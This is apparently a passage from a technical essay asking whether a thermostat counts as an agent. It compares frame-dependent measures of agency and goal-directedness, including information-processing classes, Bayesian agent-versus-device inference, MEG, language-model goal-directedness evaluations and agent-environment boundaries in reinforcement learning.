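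The score depends on where the boundary is drawn. If the candidate individual is the switch and the room together, its past provides 0.72 bits about its future, about ten times as much as for the switch alone. Adding variables to a system can never reduce the information that its past carries about its future, so the universe as a whole scores at least as high as anything within it. Picking out organisms therefore requires some correction for size, and different corrections can favour different boundaries.

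Other researchers have used integrated information to look for boundaries. It measures how far the parts of a system constrain one another beyond what each part does alone. Aguilera, Alquézar and Bedia tested such measures on a simple simulated system in *Agency and Integrated Information in a Minimal Sensorimotor Model*. This approach is closer to the idea of a self-maintaining network, since the measure increases with interdependence and not just size, but someone still has to choose the variables before calculating anything.

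### Three classes of information processing

Kagan and colleagues focus on how a system transforms its input rather than on its boundaries. They argue that behaviour is a poor guide to agency, because the best poker player can still lose through bad luck and very different mechanisms can produce the same behaviour. They sort systems into three classes, writing I for the input, R for the response and ε for random noise.

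In Class I, the system reacts without memory:

R(t) = α(t) I(t) + ε(t)

The factor α may change over time, but never because of the input. Anyone who knows α can calculate the input from the response, apart from the effect of noise. An ordinary electrical resistor is an example.

In Class II, a fixed transformation 𝒯 changes the input in a way that one cannot reverse, and the response may depend on past inputs:

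R(t) = 𝒯[I(t)] + ε(t)

Their main example is a memristor, a circuit component whose resistance depends on the voltage or current it has already experienced.

In Class III, the transformation itself changes in response to what the system has done:

Rₜ = 𝒯ₜ[Iₜ] + εₜ

𝒯ₜ₊₁ = 𝒢(𝒯ₜ, Rₜ)

Kagan and colleagues put biological neural networks in Class III, along with a modified memristor that slowly adjusts its own sensitivity. They claim that a system must belong to this class to be an agent, but that this alone is not enough. If they are right, a plain thermostat is not an agent, whatever goal anyone attributes to it.

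They object that frame-dependence would make agency a property of perspective. The objection assumes that whatever depends on a frame is subjective, but the train passenger's velocity depends on a frame and is not subjective. Still, their own proposal would be a good reply to Abel and colleagues if every competent observer classified a given system the same way.

### One thermostat in all three classes

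Kagan and colleagues don't seem to place the thermostat in a single class. They list "classical on/off thermostats" as examples of Class I and "Bang Bang thermostats" as examples of Class II, but these names ordinarily describe the same device. In control engineering, "bang-bang" means switching between fully on and fully off.

The equations don't support the Class I listing either. A thermostat that switches on below 20° gives the same response at 12° as at 19°, so nobody can recover the temperature from the response. Kagan and colleagues say that a Class II transformation can include thresholds. Their simulated Class I thermostat avoids the problem because it works more like a timer, switching between two settings according to a regular square wave generated independently of the input.

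Many real thermostats use two thresholds to avoid constant clicking. Suppose one switches the heater on below 19°, switches it off at 21° or above, and otherwise leaves it as it is. At 20° its response depends on what happened before, so it has a memory. Here are two descriptions of it:

| | Fixed rule with a memory | Rule that changes |
|---|---|---|
| What the device stores | Whether the heater is on | The current threshold, 19° or 21° |
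| How it responds | Applies the two-threshold rule above | Heats if the room is below the current threshold |
| What happens next | It remembers the new heater setting | The threshold becomes 21° after "on" and 19° after "off" |
| Class | II | III |

The two descriptions give the same response to every sequence of temperatures. If the room is at 18°, the heater comes on and the threshold rises to 21°, so the heater stays on at 20°. At 21°, the heater goes off and the threshold drops to 19°, so the heater now stays off at 20°. In the right-hand column, each response changes the transformation that applies to the next input, as the Class III equations require. The class therefore depends on how someone models the device, in particular on what they call a state and what they call a rule.

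The memristor has the same problem. Kagan and colleagues put ordinary memristors in Class II because the law governing their resistance never changes. But current flowing through an ordinary memristor changes its resistance, and therefore how it transforms the next voltage, so the Class III equations fit it too. The self-adjusting memristor they put in Class III also follows fixed laws, with constant adaptation rates and targets, and differs only in having more internal variables.

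A convention might determine which class a system belongs to, but the obvious ones fail. If a system belongs to the highest class that any description gives it, the two-threshold thermostat is in Class III. If it belongs to the lowest, Class III is empty, because one can always store 𝒯 as part of the system's state and treat 𝒢 as a fixed rule. Requiring the rule to change much more slowly than the state would be more promising. The self-adjusting memristor works this way, but someone would have to decide how much slower the rule must change.

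Kagan and colleagues also offer tests that use only inputs and outputs, so rewriting the equations cannot affect the results. In one, they drive a device with a repeating signal and plot its output against its input. The simulated thermostat gives two fixed lines, the ordinary memristor retraces a loop, and the self-adjusting memristor's loop drifts. The two-threshold thermostat would also retrace its loop, so it would not count as adaptive on this test under either description.

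That is progress towards an invariant, but the result can depend on how long the experimenter watches. Even an ordinary memristor drifts before it settles, and Kagan and colleagues plot only the last 50 seconds of a 130-second simulation. In another test, they vary the input frequency from 0.1 to 10 cycles per second and check whether the strength of the response changes. The response of a simple low-pass filter, which they place in Class II, would change because the filter weakens fast signals. They acknowledge that such a change can indicate either memory or adaptation.

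A system's class also depends on where its boundaries are drawn. The class is that of the highest-order process the system contains, so a thermostat and the person who keeps adjusting it, taken as one system, are in Class III. Kagan and colleagues note that boundaries are often fuzzy, especially when one system operates inside another, but their classes provide no way to choose which system to test.

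### Placing the source of action at a higher level

*A Mathematical Formalization of Self-Determining Agency* places the important boundary inside the system, between two levels of description. The body and its environment together form the lower level, which changes continuously. Each agent has its own upper level, which changes in discrete steps and starts the agent's actions.

An upper level can easily turn out to be idle. A room's average temperature cannot change unless the motion of its molecules changes, and anyone who can predict the molecules can do without the average. In symbols, if the upper-level quantity is a function b of the lower-level state x, one can substitute it into the lower-level law p and make it disappear:

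xₜ₊₁ = p(xₜ, b(xₜ)) = p′(xₜ)

To avoid this, the model adds a list of symbols, c, with a law of its own. Leaving out the external inputs, it becomes

xₜ₊₁ = p(xₜ, error(cₜ, xₜ))

cₜ₊₁ = P(cₜ)

The symbols represent an equation that the system tries to satisfy. In the paper's example, two neural networks X and Y must give the same result in either order (XY = YX). Feedback adjusts the networks until the error disappears. When P, the law that plays the part of "I", rewrites the symbols, there is a new error to remove and the system starts to act again.

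A programmable thermostat has a similar structure, since a schedule changes the target in discrete steps and feedback brings the temperature toward it. The model excludes the thermostat because its target is an absolute temperature, on a scale that people agreed on and the device could not have set for itself. The paper leaves aside how a system determines its boundary with the environment, and it concedes that how the system arrives at "meaningful" goals is not yet fully clear.

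Another difficulty is that the model is supposed to be physically possible, so some physical memory has to store the symbols. If a modeller counts that memory as part of x, then c becomes a function of x, the two laws merge into one, and the upper level is idle by the paper's own argument. Whether the system determines itself therefore depends on which physical quantities the modeller assigns to the lower level.

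## The view that predictive success selects the frame

An observer who cannot identify a thermostat's boundary or the source of its actions from its physical organisation can instead compare how well different descriptions predict its behaviour. The thermostat counts as an agent if "it wants the room to be warm" predicts its behaviour better than an account of its mechanism does. Abel and colleagues mention this selection rule, drawn from Dennett, without endorsing it.

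Orseau and colleagues call a system described by its mechanism a "device" and a system described by its goal an "agent". They use a system's behaviour to calculate the probability that it is an agent rather than a device. In their informal examples, a falling stone should count as a device, AlphaGo's network should count as an agent, and the thermostat should fall near the middle.

### Two averages and Bayes' rule

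A device is a function that takes the history so far and gives a probability to each possible next output. The observer doesn't know which device they are looking at, so they average over a whole class of devices, giving each device d a weight w_d in advance:

M_d = Σ w_d × (probability that d gave to the observed outputs)

The weights add up to 1, and devices that predict well count for more as the record grows.

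Agents need an extra step, because a goal predicts nothing until someone works out how a system with that goal would act. For each utility function u, Orseau and colleagues find the actions with the highest expected future utility in the given environment. They allow for mistakes by assuming an ε-greedy policy, which takes one of the best actions with probability 1 − ε and one of the others with probability ε. The observer doesn't know the error rate either, so they average over every ε from 0 to 1. Suppose there are A possible actions, only one of them is best at each of T steps, and the system takes it T⁺ times. The probability of its actions is then

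π_u = 1 / [(T + 1) × C(T, T⁺) × (A − 1)^(T − T⁺)]

where C(T, T⁺) is the number of ways to choose T⁺ steps out of T. With four possible moves, 20 perfect steps have a loss of ln 21 ≈ 3.0 nats, and five mistakes among the 20 raise it to 18.2. Guessing blindly would cost 20 × ln 4 ≈ 27.7. The agent average then runs over all the goals the observer admits:

M_g = Σ w_u × π_u

With four equally weighted goals, not knowing which one is right adds at most ln 4 ≈ 1.4 nats. Finally, Orseau and colleagues give agents and devices a prior probability of 1/2 each, and Bayes' rule gives

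P(agent | behaviour) = M_g / (M_g + M_d)

The odds in favour of an agent are therefore e^(device loss − agent loss). If the agent loss is 3 nats lower than the device loss, the odds are about 20 to 1.

### The thermostat's narrow margin

One can apply the formulas of Orseau and colleagues to the thermostat and room used earlier, though they did not do this calculation for a thermostat. Over 100 typical steps, the thermostat reads "warm" 80 times and "cold" 20 times.

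For devices, they keep a tally of past actions in each context and start every tally with one imaginary count per action. If the context is the latest reading, the thermostat always does the same thing in each context. The tallies then give probability 1/81 to the full sequence of 80 responses to "warm" and 1/21 to the full sequence of 20 responses to "cold". The device loss is ln 81 + ln 21 ≈ 7.44 nats.

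For agents, suppose the goal from the wall-unit frame is among those admitted. The thermostat always takes the single best action for this goal, so the loss is ln 101 ≈ 4.62 nats, plus the logarithm of the number of goals if the others predict badly. The thermostat counts as an agent by about 4 to 1 with four goals and as a device by more than 2 to 1 with 40, with the odds even at about 17 goals.

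The result also depends on which devices the observer admits. If a device can respond to the last switch command as well as the reading, there are more contexts to learn, and the device loss rises to 10.20 nats. The agent description then has the lower loss until the observer admits about 266 goals. The thermostat does lie near the middle, but which side it falls on depends on the sizes of the two classes.

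### Trajectories on a grid

Orseau and colleagues tested their method on a simulated grid with walls and four balloons (red, green, blue and magenta). The system is a triangle that can move up, down, left or right, and the experimenter can choose its moves. The only possible goals are reaching one of the balloons. Devices respond to the kind of cell in front of the triangle and to its last move, so there are 24 contexts and about 280 trillion possible deterministic rules.

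| Behaviour | Device loss (nats) | Agent loss (nats) | Odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Running in circles for 25 steps | 18.01 | 37.48 | Device, about 290 million to 1 |
| Going straight to the magenta balloon | 18.16 | 11.31 | Agent, about 940 to 1 |
| Taking a roundabout route to the blue balloon | 83.53 | 72.04 | Agent, about 98,000 to 1 |
| Turning whenever it faces a wall | 20.09 | 45.55 | Device, over 100 billion to 1 |
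| Moving at random for 100 steps | 141.64 | 144.11 | Device, about 12 to 1 |

The odds in the table follow from the losses. The posteriors the paper prints for circling and wall-following don't match its losses, though they favour the same side.

The equal prior matters less than one might expect. Someone who started with odds of 1,000 to 1 that moving triangles are agents would still have to call the wall-follower a device, though starting odds of 1,000 to 1 that they are devices would narrowly overturn the verdict on the direct path.

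The roundabout route took 66 steps when 36 would have been enough, yet it is stronger evidence of an agent than the direct route. A long record can supply more evidence than a short one, even when it contains many mistakes. The posterior therefore measures how sure the observer should be that the triangle is an agent, not the degree to which it is one.

The random trajectory shows a different limit of the method. Guessing uniformly among the four possible moves would give a loss of 100 × ln 4 ≈ 138.6 nats over 100 moves, and both descriptions do worse than that. The method still gives the device a probability of 92%, but only because it assumes that every trajectory comes from an agent or a device, and the device's loss is slightly smaller.

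None of the four goals that Orseau and colleagues use expresses "wants to avoid walls", though they remark that one might be tempted to describe the wall-follower this way. Adding this goal would probably not have made the agent description succeed. In the middle of a room, every direction avoids the walls equally well, so the goal would be of little use for predicting movement there.

### A triangle that changes its mind

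In another trajectory, the triangle heads for one balloon, turns away before reaching it and goes to the green one instead. None of the four goals explains the whole path. If the triangle wanted the first balloon, everything after the turn was a mistake, and if it wanted the green one, it started badly. With one goal for the entire trajectory, the agent loss is 92.14 nats against 64.49 for devices:

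92.14 − 64.49 ≈ 27.7 nats, or about a trillion to 1 for a device

But people often change goals partway through a journey, so Orseau and colleagues also tried a class of agents that can switch. After step t, the current goal keeps a share t/(t + 1) of its probability, and the remaining 1/(t + 1) is spread over all the goals. A switch at step 20 costs about ln 21 + ln 4 ≈ 4.4 nats. In return, the later moves no longer count as mistakes, and the agent loss falls to 30.30 nats:

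64.49 − 30.30 ≈ 34.2 nats, or about 700 trillion to 1 for an agent

The calculation also tracks which goal looks most likely at each moment. For much of the early path, it rules out the magenta balloon but cannot distinguish between the other three. It singles out green only after the triangle has passed the entrance to a corridor in the middle of the grid.

Both calculations used the same path, devices and equal prior. They differed only in which agents the observer admitted, and this difference reversed an overwhelming result.

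A defender of the method can reply that predictive success settles this choice too. The switching class predicts far better on this path, and Orseau and colleagues report that it performs about as well as the fixed-goal class on the others, so an observer has good reason to use it throughout. This is a fair reply for the agents, but nobody tried devices that could change their rule partway or remember more than their last move. The agent description also uses a complete map of the grid to calculate the best route from every square, while a device responds only to the cell in front of it. The result therefore covers only these particular agents and devices, and a richer class of devices might or might not have predicted better than the agents.

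The observer also cannot solve the problem by allowing every environment and goal. McGregor, timorl and Virgo (2025) proved in *Formalising the intentional stance 2* that for every deterministic policy there is some combination of environment and goal for which it is the only optimal policy. In their construction, the system succeeds with probability 3/4 at each step, as long as it has done exactly what the policy would do. After a single deviation, further success is impossible. The goal is to succeed at least once, and only a system that never deviates is certain to do so.

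One could build such an environment for the wall-following triangle or for a thermostat stuck at "on". If observers may attribute any goal, and beliefs about any environment, then every deterministic device is a perfect agent. McGregor and colleagues therefore question whether one can separate agents from non-agents as Orseau and colleagues propose, a method that assumes both classes are well defined.

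Contrived goals would do less harm if they carried very little weight. Orseau and colleagues suggest weights that fall with the length of a description (Solomonoff's prior), or with both its length and its running time (the speed prior). Either choice makes the verdict depend on a measure of simplicity.

### Measuring a goal against blind guessing

*Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024) also avoids choosing a class of devices, because its measure doesn't use devices. The measure, maximum entropy goal-directedness (MEG), compares predictions based on the goal with predictions that give every action the same probability.

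Their example is a mouse in the middle of a grid, with cheese to the left or the right. The mouse can smell which side the cheese is on, and it goes towards the cheese 80% of the time. The calculation has four steps:

1. Choose the decision to explain and a candidate utility function. Here, getting the cheese is worth +1 and missing it is worth −1.
2. For each level of success that is possible, find the most random policy that achieves it. This avoids assuming anything about the mouse beyond how well it does.
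3. Among these policies, pick the one that best predicts the mouse.
4. Subtract the score of blind guessing.

For a single decision, the policies in step 2 give each action a probability proportional to exp(β × expected utility). The number β measures how reliably the system pursues the goal. At β = 0 it acts at random, and as β grows it approaches perfection. The measure is then

MEG = max over β of E[ Σ ( log π_β(action) − log(1/A) ) ]

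where the sum runs over decisions, A is the number of actions available, and the average E is over what the system actually does. For the mouse, the best value is β = ln 2, which makes the predicted chance of going towards the cheese exactly 0.8:

Goal-based prediction: 0.8 ln 0.8 + 0.2 ln 0.2 ≈ −0.50

Blind guessing: ln 0.5 ≈ −0.69

MEG: −0.50 + 0.69 = 0.19 nats

A mouse that always found the cheese would score ln 2 ≈ 0.69, the maximum for a single decision between two actions, and one that chose at random would score 0. The randomly moving triangle would also score 0, apart from the effect of accidental patterns in its moves. This is a more sensible result than calling the triangle a device with 92% confidence.

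MacDermott and colleagues proved that multiplying the utility function by any nonzero number, or adding a constant to it, doesn't change MEG. Observers who score getting the cheese as +1 and missing it as −1 therefore agree with those who use 10 and 0. This invariance covers only a narrow range of frames. Because the multiplier can be negative, a mouse that always runs away from the cheese also scores 0.69. MacDermott and colleagues suggest attaching a minus sign to such scores if this seems wrong.

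### A working thermostat and a broken one

The two frames for the thermostat give opposite results on this measure. In the wall-unit frame, where heating carries a penalty, the thermostat's policy is the only optimal one and scores the maximum of 0.69 nats per step.

In the heating-system frame, where the goal is a warm room however much power that takes, the thermostat's long-run score is zero, because tossing a coin at every step to decide whether to heat would keep the room warm just as often, on four steps in five. The thermostat uses less power than the coin would, since it runs the heater on one step in five instead of one in two, but saving power doesn't raise the score in this frame.

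The result is even more counterintuitive for a thermostat stuck at "on". It scores the full 0.69 nats per step for the goal of keeping the room warm no matter what, because no other policy keeps the room warm all the time. By this measure, the broken thermostat is perfectly directed at warmth, while the working one is not directed at it at all.

The broken thermostat's score depends on counting "off" as a possible action. If "on" is its only action, then A = 1, blind guessing is always right, and the score is zero. Dennett's lectern likewise counts as maximally directed at staying where it is if the observer lists leaving among its possible actions.

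Dennett dismisses the lectern's supposed desires because they predict nothing new, and comparing agents with devices preserves that reason. Over 100 steps, the tally method gives a log loss of 4.62 nats for a simple device that always stays put and up to 6.00 nats for an agent with one of four equally weighted goals. This favors treating the lectern as a device by as much as 4 to 1. MEG compares goals only with blind guessing, so it avoids having to choose a device class but gives up Dennett's reason for excluding the lectern.

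### What the cliff experiments found

MacDermott and colleagues tried MEG in CliffWorld, a 4-by-10 grid. The walker starts in the top left corner and tries to reach the top right. A cliff runs along the top row between the two corners, and with probability 0.3 the wind blows the walker one square further up than its move would take it. The goal is worth +10, the cliff −10 and every other square −1.

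They first made the walker less competent by adding random moves. Measured against the environment's reward, its goal-directedness was 2.4 nats when one move in ten was random and 0.20 when one in two was. When they instead used a small neural network to search for the best-fitting utility function, the same walkers scored 26.1 and 2.9. An observer who considers only the environment's reward will therefore find much less goal-directedness than one who fits a goal to the behaviour.

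The gap is surprising, because a walker with one random move in ten is still mostly pursuing the official reward. It probably arises because MEG models an agent as often making mistakes that lose little reward and rarely making ones that lose a lot, while this walker errs as often beside the cliff as anywhere else. Matching the walker's poor results requires a low β, and the model then predicts far more wandering than actually happens. Orseau and colleagues instead assume the same error rate everywhere, and their class of agents would describe the walker almost perfectly. Two observers could agree on the walker's goal and still disagree about how strongly its behaviour indicates that goal.

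In the second experiment, the walkers behaved optimally, but the goal grew from one square to four. The table gives the scores in nats. The scores for the fitted goal are averages over several runs.

| Squares in the goal | Score for the official reward | Score for the fitted goal |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 37.8 | 34.3 |
| 2 | 21.4 | 32.1 |
| 3 | 16.8 | 33.6 |
| 4 | 18.9 | 35.4 |

MacDermott and colleagues conclude that the score for the official reward falls as the task gets easier because more policies do well by accident. That fits the overall drop, but not the small rise between three squares and four. The score for the fitted goal barely changes, because the walker always heads for the nearest part of the goal and so looks as if it wants only those squares. In the one-square case, the fitted goal scores below the official reward, probably because the search may miss the best utility function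 and so gives only a lower bound.

### What the observer has to fix first

MacDermott and colleagues acknowledge how much MEG depends on the choice of variables. If the goal may refer to the system's own actions, every deterministic policy scores the maximum for the goal of doing what it does. They avoid this by excluding actions from the goal, but the stuck thermostat shows that this is not enough, since its goal concerns only the room. MEG can also miss a goal if the system pursues something that the observer has not measured. An observer who recorded only the temperature, and scored every reading by the same rule, would find no goal in the working thermostat.

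The level of detail also affects how much goal-directedness can be found. The limit is ln 4 ≈ 1.39 nats per step if the triangle's moves are recorded as up, down, left or right, but ln 2 ≈ 0.69 if they are recorded only as vertical or horizontal. Raw loss also depends on the level of detail, because coarser outputs are easier to predict, and a system with only one possible output is perfectly predictable. An analyst therefore cannot choose the boundary or the interface just by picking the lower loss or the higher MEG, since both scores can be calculated only after deciding what counts as an output.

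One theorem provides a modest kind of conversion rule between different choices of variables. If a system influences a later outcome T only through a nearer outcome S, its MEG for S is at least as high as its MEG for T. For example, if the thermostat affects a tenant's comfort only through the temperature, it must appear at least as directed at the temperature as at the comfort. An observer who studies comfort can therefore put a lower limit on the MEG that an observer who studies temperature will find.

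MEG also requires an environment for trying out different policies, so recordings of behaviour are not enough. It describes behaviour only in the situations that actually arise, so two almost identical policies can receive very different scores if a different first move takes them to different parts of the environment. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (Bellot, Richens and Everitt, 2025) derives bounds on how well past behaviour can predict an agent in new environments, assuming that a model of the world guides the agent's behaviour.

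Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, go further and argue that no such measure can be objective. Some of their counterexamples are weaker than they look. In one, a grid contains no cheese, so wandering at random is as good a way of seeking cheese as any other. In another, a mouse will fall into a black hole whichever way it goes. They take the first to show that any agent is goal-directed towards whatever it cannot affect. But if every policy has the same expected utility, the most random policy in step 2 chooses uniformly among actions, and MEG is zero. Rajcic and Søgaard correctly reply that zero is then also the highest possible score, but that does not make it a high score.

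Their point about granularity is more serious. Goals that are best served by the same actions in the test receive the same score, so we can't tell from the score whether a mouse that runs to the cheese wants this piece, any cheese or simply food. They also describe two mice competing for the same cheese, where each mouse's best move depends on what the other will do. The calculation can then grow exponentially with the number of possible decisions.

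They conclude that such a score indicates only how well a formal model fits a system. That seems right, but other people can check the fit whichever goal they prefer. The scores don't give them a reason to prefer one goal over another, and Dennett allowed in his essay *Real Patterns* that the choice among descriptions may depend on the observer's purposes.

### Capability and distraction in language models

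A low score can also mean that a system is trying and failing. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, object that earlier measures, including MEG and the method of Orseau and colleagues, do not separate goal-directedness from ability. They compare a system with what it could have achieved by making full use of its own capabilities:

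GD = (actual reward − random reward) / (reward at full capability − random reward)

The thermostat scores 1 in the wall-unit frame because it earns 0.7, the most possible, while a coin toss would earn 0.55. In the heating-system frame it scores (0.8 − 0.8)/(1 − 0.8) = 0, provided that it is capable of leaving the heater on. If it isn't, it has done all it could, and a different verdict may be appropriate. The observer therefore also has to decide in advance what the system is capable of.

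Everitt and colleagues estimate capability by testing the parts of a task separately. In one task, a language model has to build the tallest tower it can from two blocks, and it can measure each block any number of times with a noisy instrument. They record how accurately the model estimates the height of a single block when that is its only task, then simulate the towers it would build if it measured as carefully in the full task. Most of the models they tested in March and April 2025 did worse than these simulations, often because they took fewer measurements when measuring was only the first step. Prompts meant to motivate them helped only somewhat.

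A later experiment shows how a goal can predict behaviour well and still leave something out. In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) had the language model GPT-OSS-20B navigate grids to a goal square. Rotating or reflecting a grid made no statistically significant difference to its performance, as one would expect if the goal, rather than some quirk of the layout, accounts for its moves.

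Arghal and colleagues then placed a key in a grid that had no door for it to open. The agent still chose an optimal action 97.2% of the time, so "it wants to reach the goal square" still described its behaviour extremely well. Yet the agent picked up the useless key in 17% of runs, and 75% of its mistakes were moves towards the key. When two routes were equally short and only one had a useless key on it, the agent collected the key in 67.3% of runs. An observer who assumes that the agent wants only to reach the goal square has to treat the detours as random errors, while one who also assumes an attraction to keys can predict many of them.

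Arghal and colleagues also decoded a rough map of the grid from the model's internal activity, including the approximate positions of the agent and the goal. They argue that behavioural tests should be combined with this kind of evidence. *Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems* (Xu and Rivera, 2024) likewise combines the intentional stance with a study of a system's internal workings, and uses more complex environments than the small grids of Orseau and colleagues.

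Rajcic and Søgaard doubt that goals leave a recognisable trace inside a system. They trained up to 1,000 simple networks, each on one of two tasks, and their classifiers could not tell from the raw weights which task a network had learned. But networks with very different weights can do the same job, so this failure is only weak evidence that a goal can't be found in a network's activity while it runs.

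## Defining frames mathematically and finding what they share

Every test of the thermostat's agency so far has depended on something the observer fixed beforehand, such as a boundary, a class of devices or a price for heating. A mathematical definition of a frame would include all of these choices. Abel and colleagues left that definition to later work, and nobody seems to have published one since.

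*To Throw a Stone with Six Birds* comes closest to defining a frame mathematically. It represents a level of description as four objects, none of which is a goal: a way of grouping detailed states into coarse ones, a law for how states change after each action, a budget, and a rule for which actions the system can take within it. *Substantive Agency and Computational Non-Anticipability* (2026) defines a "substantive agency frame", but as part of an argument about whether computers can quickly solve every problem whose solutions they can quickly check. Its frames describe choices still open before an act, which is a different subject.

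### A frame as four objects

One can assemble a definition from the parts that Abel and colleagues name. The version below is only an illustration, and they might define a frame quite differently. Let x be the thing that the observers are asking about, such as the thermostat's switch. A frame is then

f = (B, V, G, K)

- B is a boundary that contains x. It determines the interface, and so which policy the system has.
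- V is the set of variables in a causal model.
- G is a criterion for whether the system is pursuing a meaningful goal.
- K is the set of changes in behaviour that count as adaptation.

As before, the system has to pass three tests. With 1 for a pass and 0 for a fail, and with the parts of the frame that each test uses, the verdict is

v(x, f) = source(x; B, V) × goal(x; B, G) × adaptive(x; B, G, K)

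The boundary appears in every factor because the tests require knowing the inputs and outputs. G appears in the last factor because adaptation has to serve the goal.

Requiring every boundary to contain x ensures that the observers are judging the same thing. One observer may draw the boundary around the plastic box, and another around the box and the heater. Both boundaries contain the switch, so the observers can still disagree about whether it belongs to an agent.

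Let 𝓕 be the set of admissible frames. The verdict on a system x is frame-dependent when v(x, f) ≠ v(x, f′) for some f and f′ in 𝓕. Proving this requires specifying 𝓕 without first looking at the verdicts, then finding two frames in it that give different verdicts on x. One such system, perhaps a thermostat, is enough to prove that some verdicts are frame-dependent. Proving it for all systems requires such a pair of frames for each one, and a wall that failed to count as an agent in every admissible frame would be a counterexample.

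### When observers can convert each other's verdicts

A quantity q is invariant if q(x, f) = q(x, f′) for every f and f′ in 𝓕. A conversion rule from f to f′ is a function T such that, for every system x,

q(x, f′) = T(q(x, f))

For the passenger on the train, T subtracts 30 metres per second. Such a rule exists exactly when any two systems with the same value in f also have the same value in f′.

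Verdicts on agency make this condition hard to meet, because a yes or no carries so little information. There are only four possible rules for converting one yes-or-no answer into another: keep it, reverse it, always say yes, or always say no. Here are three thermostats judged only on whether any other policy would earn more:

| Thermostat | Wall-unit frame | Heating-system frame |
|---|---|---|
| Working | Yes (earns 0.7) | No (earns 0.8, when 1 is possible) |
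| Stuck at "on" | No (earns 0.5) | Yes (earns 1) |
| Stuck at "off" | No (earns 0) | No (earns 0) |

The two stuck thermostats both get the answer "no" in the wall-unit frame but get different answers in the heating-system frame. An observer who knows only the wall-unit answer therefore cannot work out the heating-system answer, even with the four rules.

The observers could exchange measurements as well as verdicts. Let w be the share of steps with a warm reading and h the share with the heater on. A thermostat scores w − h/2 in the wall-unit frame and w in the heating-system frame. Anyone who knows w and h can calculate either score, and anyone who also knows how the room behaves can work out the best possible score in each frame, and therefore the verdict. Both measurements are the same in the two frames, but they describe warmth and heating and don't determine whether the thermostat is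 an agent.

### What the admissible frames decide

If every frame is admissible, one can always choose a goal that the system fails to pursue, such as doing the opposite of whatever it does. So no system is an agent in every frame. The verdict that a system is not an agent can still be invariant, if the system fails the test for source or adaptation however one describes it.

The complete table of which frames give which verdicts is also the same in every frame. Two observers could compile the same table, but they would still need a reason to prefer some rows to others.

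Excluding frames makes more verdicts invariant. For example, let the goal be a warm room with a cost of c for each step of heating. The working thermostat earns 0.8 − 0.2c per step, one stuck at "on" earns 1 − c, and one stuck at "off" earns nothing. No other policy beats the best of these three, so the working thermostat is the best when both of these hold:

0.8 − 0.2c > 1 − c, which requires c > 1/4

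0.8 − 0.2c > 0, which requires c < 4

If a theory admits only costs between 1/4 and 4, the thermostat passes in every admissible frame. If the theory also admits a cost of zero, the thermostat passes in some frames and fails in others. The algebra is the same in both cases, so the limits on c alone act as the standard. Someone could justify those limits with facts, such as the price of electricity and how much the tenant values a warm room. But those facts are about the tenant, and the limits they support would change if the landlord started paying the bill.

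A similar question arises for the boundary between agent and environment. LuValle, Uthamacumaran and Zenil (2026), in *Causal Information Exchange as a Necessary Condition for Adaptive Regulation*, let the observer specify this boundary. They suggest that future work check whether results hold across plausible boundaries. This is sensible, but it requires a rule for which boundaries are plausible.

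Physicists have such a rule for velocity. They admit the inertial frames, in which a body with no forces acting on it keeps a constant velocity. A ball on the floor of a smoothly running train stays where it is. When the train brakes, the ball rolls forward although nothing has pushed it, so the braking carriage is not an inertial frame. Anyone with a ball can find this out, whatever frame they started with. At everyday speeds, two inertial frames moving relative to each other at a constant velocity u are related by

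x′ = x − ut

t′ = t

Velocities differ by u between the two frames but accelerations are the same, so Newton's law that force equals mass times acceleration has the same form in both. The law used to identify the frames therefore also determines the conversion rule and the invariants. The braking carriage is still a legitimate frame for many purposes, but the law is less simple there because physicists have to add a fictitious force to explain why the ball rolls.

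Nobody has found a comparable law for agency. The closest equivalent to the ball might be a system that everyone agrees is not an agent, such as a device whose output never changes. One could reject any frame that classifies it as an agent, including a frame that uses two alternating policies to make a stuck thermostat look adaptive. The ball rolls forward whatever anyone thinks about frames, but this test depends on people's judgement about agency. Observers who don't share that judgement have no reason to accept the result.

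### One learner with two boundaries

In reinforcement learning, moving the boundary between agent and environment can change the theory of a program without changing the program. *On Value Functions and the Agent-Environment Boundary* (Jiang, 2019) gives the example of software that learns to play Atari games. The software receives a screen of pixels, shrinks the image to a lower resolution and feeds it to a neural network. The program runs the same way whether we count the shrinking as part of the environment or part of the agent.

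The optimal value function, written Q*(s, a), depends on where the boundary is drawn. It gives the total future reward that the best possible play would earn, on average, after taking action a in state s, with later rewards counting for less. The state s is the full screen if the boundary comes before the shrinking, and the small picture if it comes after. Two full screens with different Q* values for the same action can shrink to the same small picture, which has only one value for that action.

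Jiang's smallest example has two situations, A and B, which are equally common, and only one possible action. The action earns 1 in A and 0 in B. The learner has only one prediction available, which is 0.5 in both. Since the learner never distinguishes A from B, someone else could describe the problem as a single situation in which the action earns 1 or 0 at random. A standard type of theorem guarantees that the learner will earn at least

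(best possible reward) − 2√(C(ε + ε′))

Here ε is the error due to limited data, and C measures how well the data cover the available actions. The term ε′ is the mean squared difference between the true expected reward and the best prediction available to the learner. With unlimited data and one action, ε = 0 and C = 1. The two descriptions then give

One situation: 0.5 − 2√0 = 0.5

Two situations: 0.5 − 2√0.25 = −0.5

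The learner actually earns 0.5 on average in both cases. The guarantee of −0.5 is useless, since the reward can never fall below zero.

The average reward of a fixed policy, measured from the usual starting conditions, does not depend on the boundary. Anyone can estimate it by running the policy many times. But the boundary does affect the best reward any policy could earn, because it determines what information a policy can use.

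This matters for any test of agency that compares a system with the best alternative. Jiang describes an extreme choice, called "boundary 0", in which all the random events that will ever affect the system are drawn at the start and stored in the state. Every later change is then deterministic. Suppose that the thermostat's room is described this way, and that a policy may look at the stored draws. The best policy for the wall-unit goal would heat a warm room only when it was about to turn cold, which happens one time in four. The room would always be warm:

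1 − (1/2 × 1/4) = 0.875 per step

The ordinary thermostat still earns 0.7. It was optimal when policies could use only the readings, but it no longer is, so it now fails the test that no other policy would earn more. No real thermostat could see the draws, which is a good reason to exclude this frame, and that reason comes from knowing what the device can sense.

### A guarantee that does not depend on the boundary

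Jiang also shows how to remove the boundary from the analysis of a learning algorithm called Fitted Q-Iteration. The algorithm learns from a fixed set of records, each containing a state s, the action a taken there, the reward r and the next state s′. It has a class of functions that it can use to predict future reward, such as all the functions that a particular neural network can compute. The procedure is as follows:

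1. Start with any function f₁ in the class.
2. For each record, calculate the target r + γ × (the largest value of f₁ at s′ over all actions). The number γ is less than 1 and reduces the weight of later rewards.
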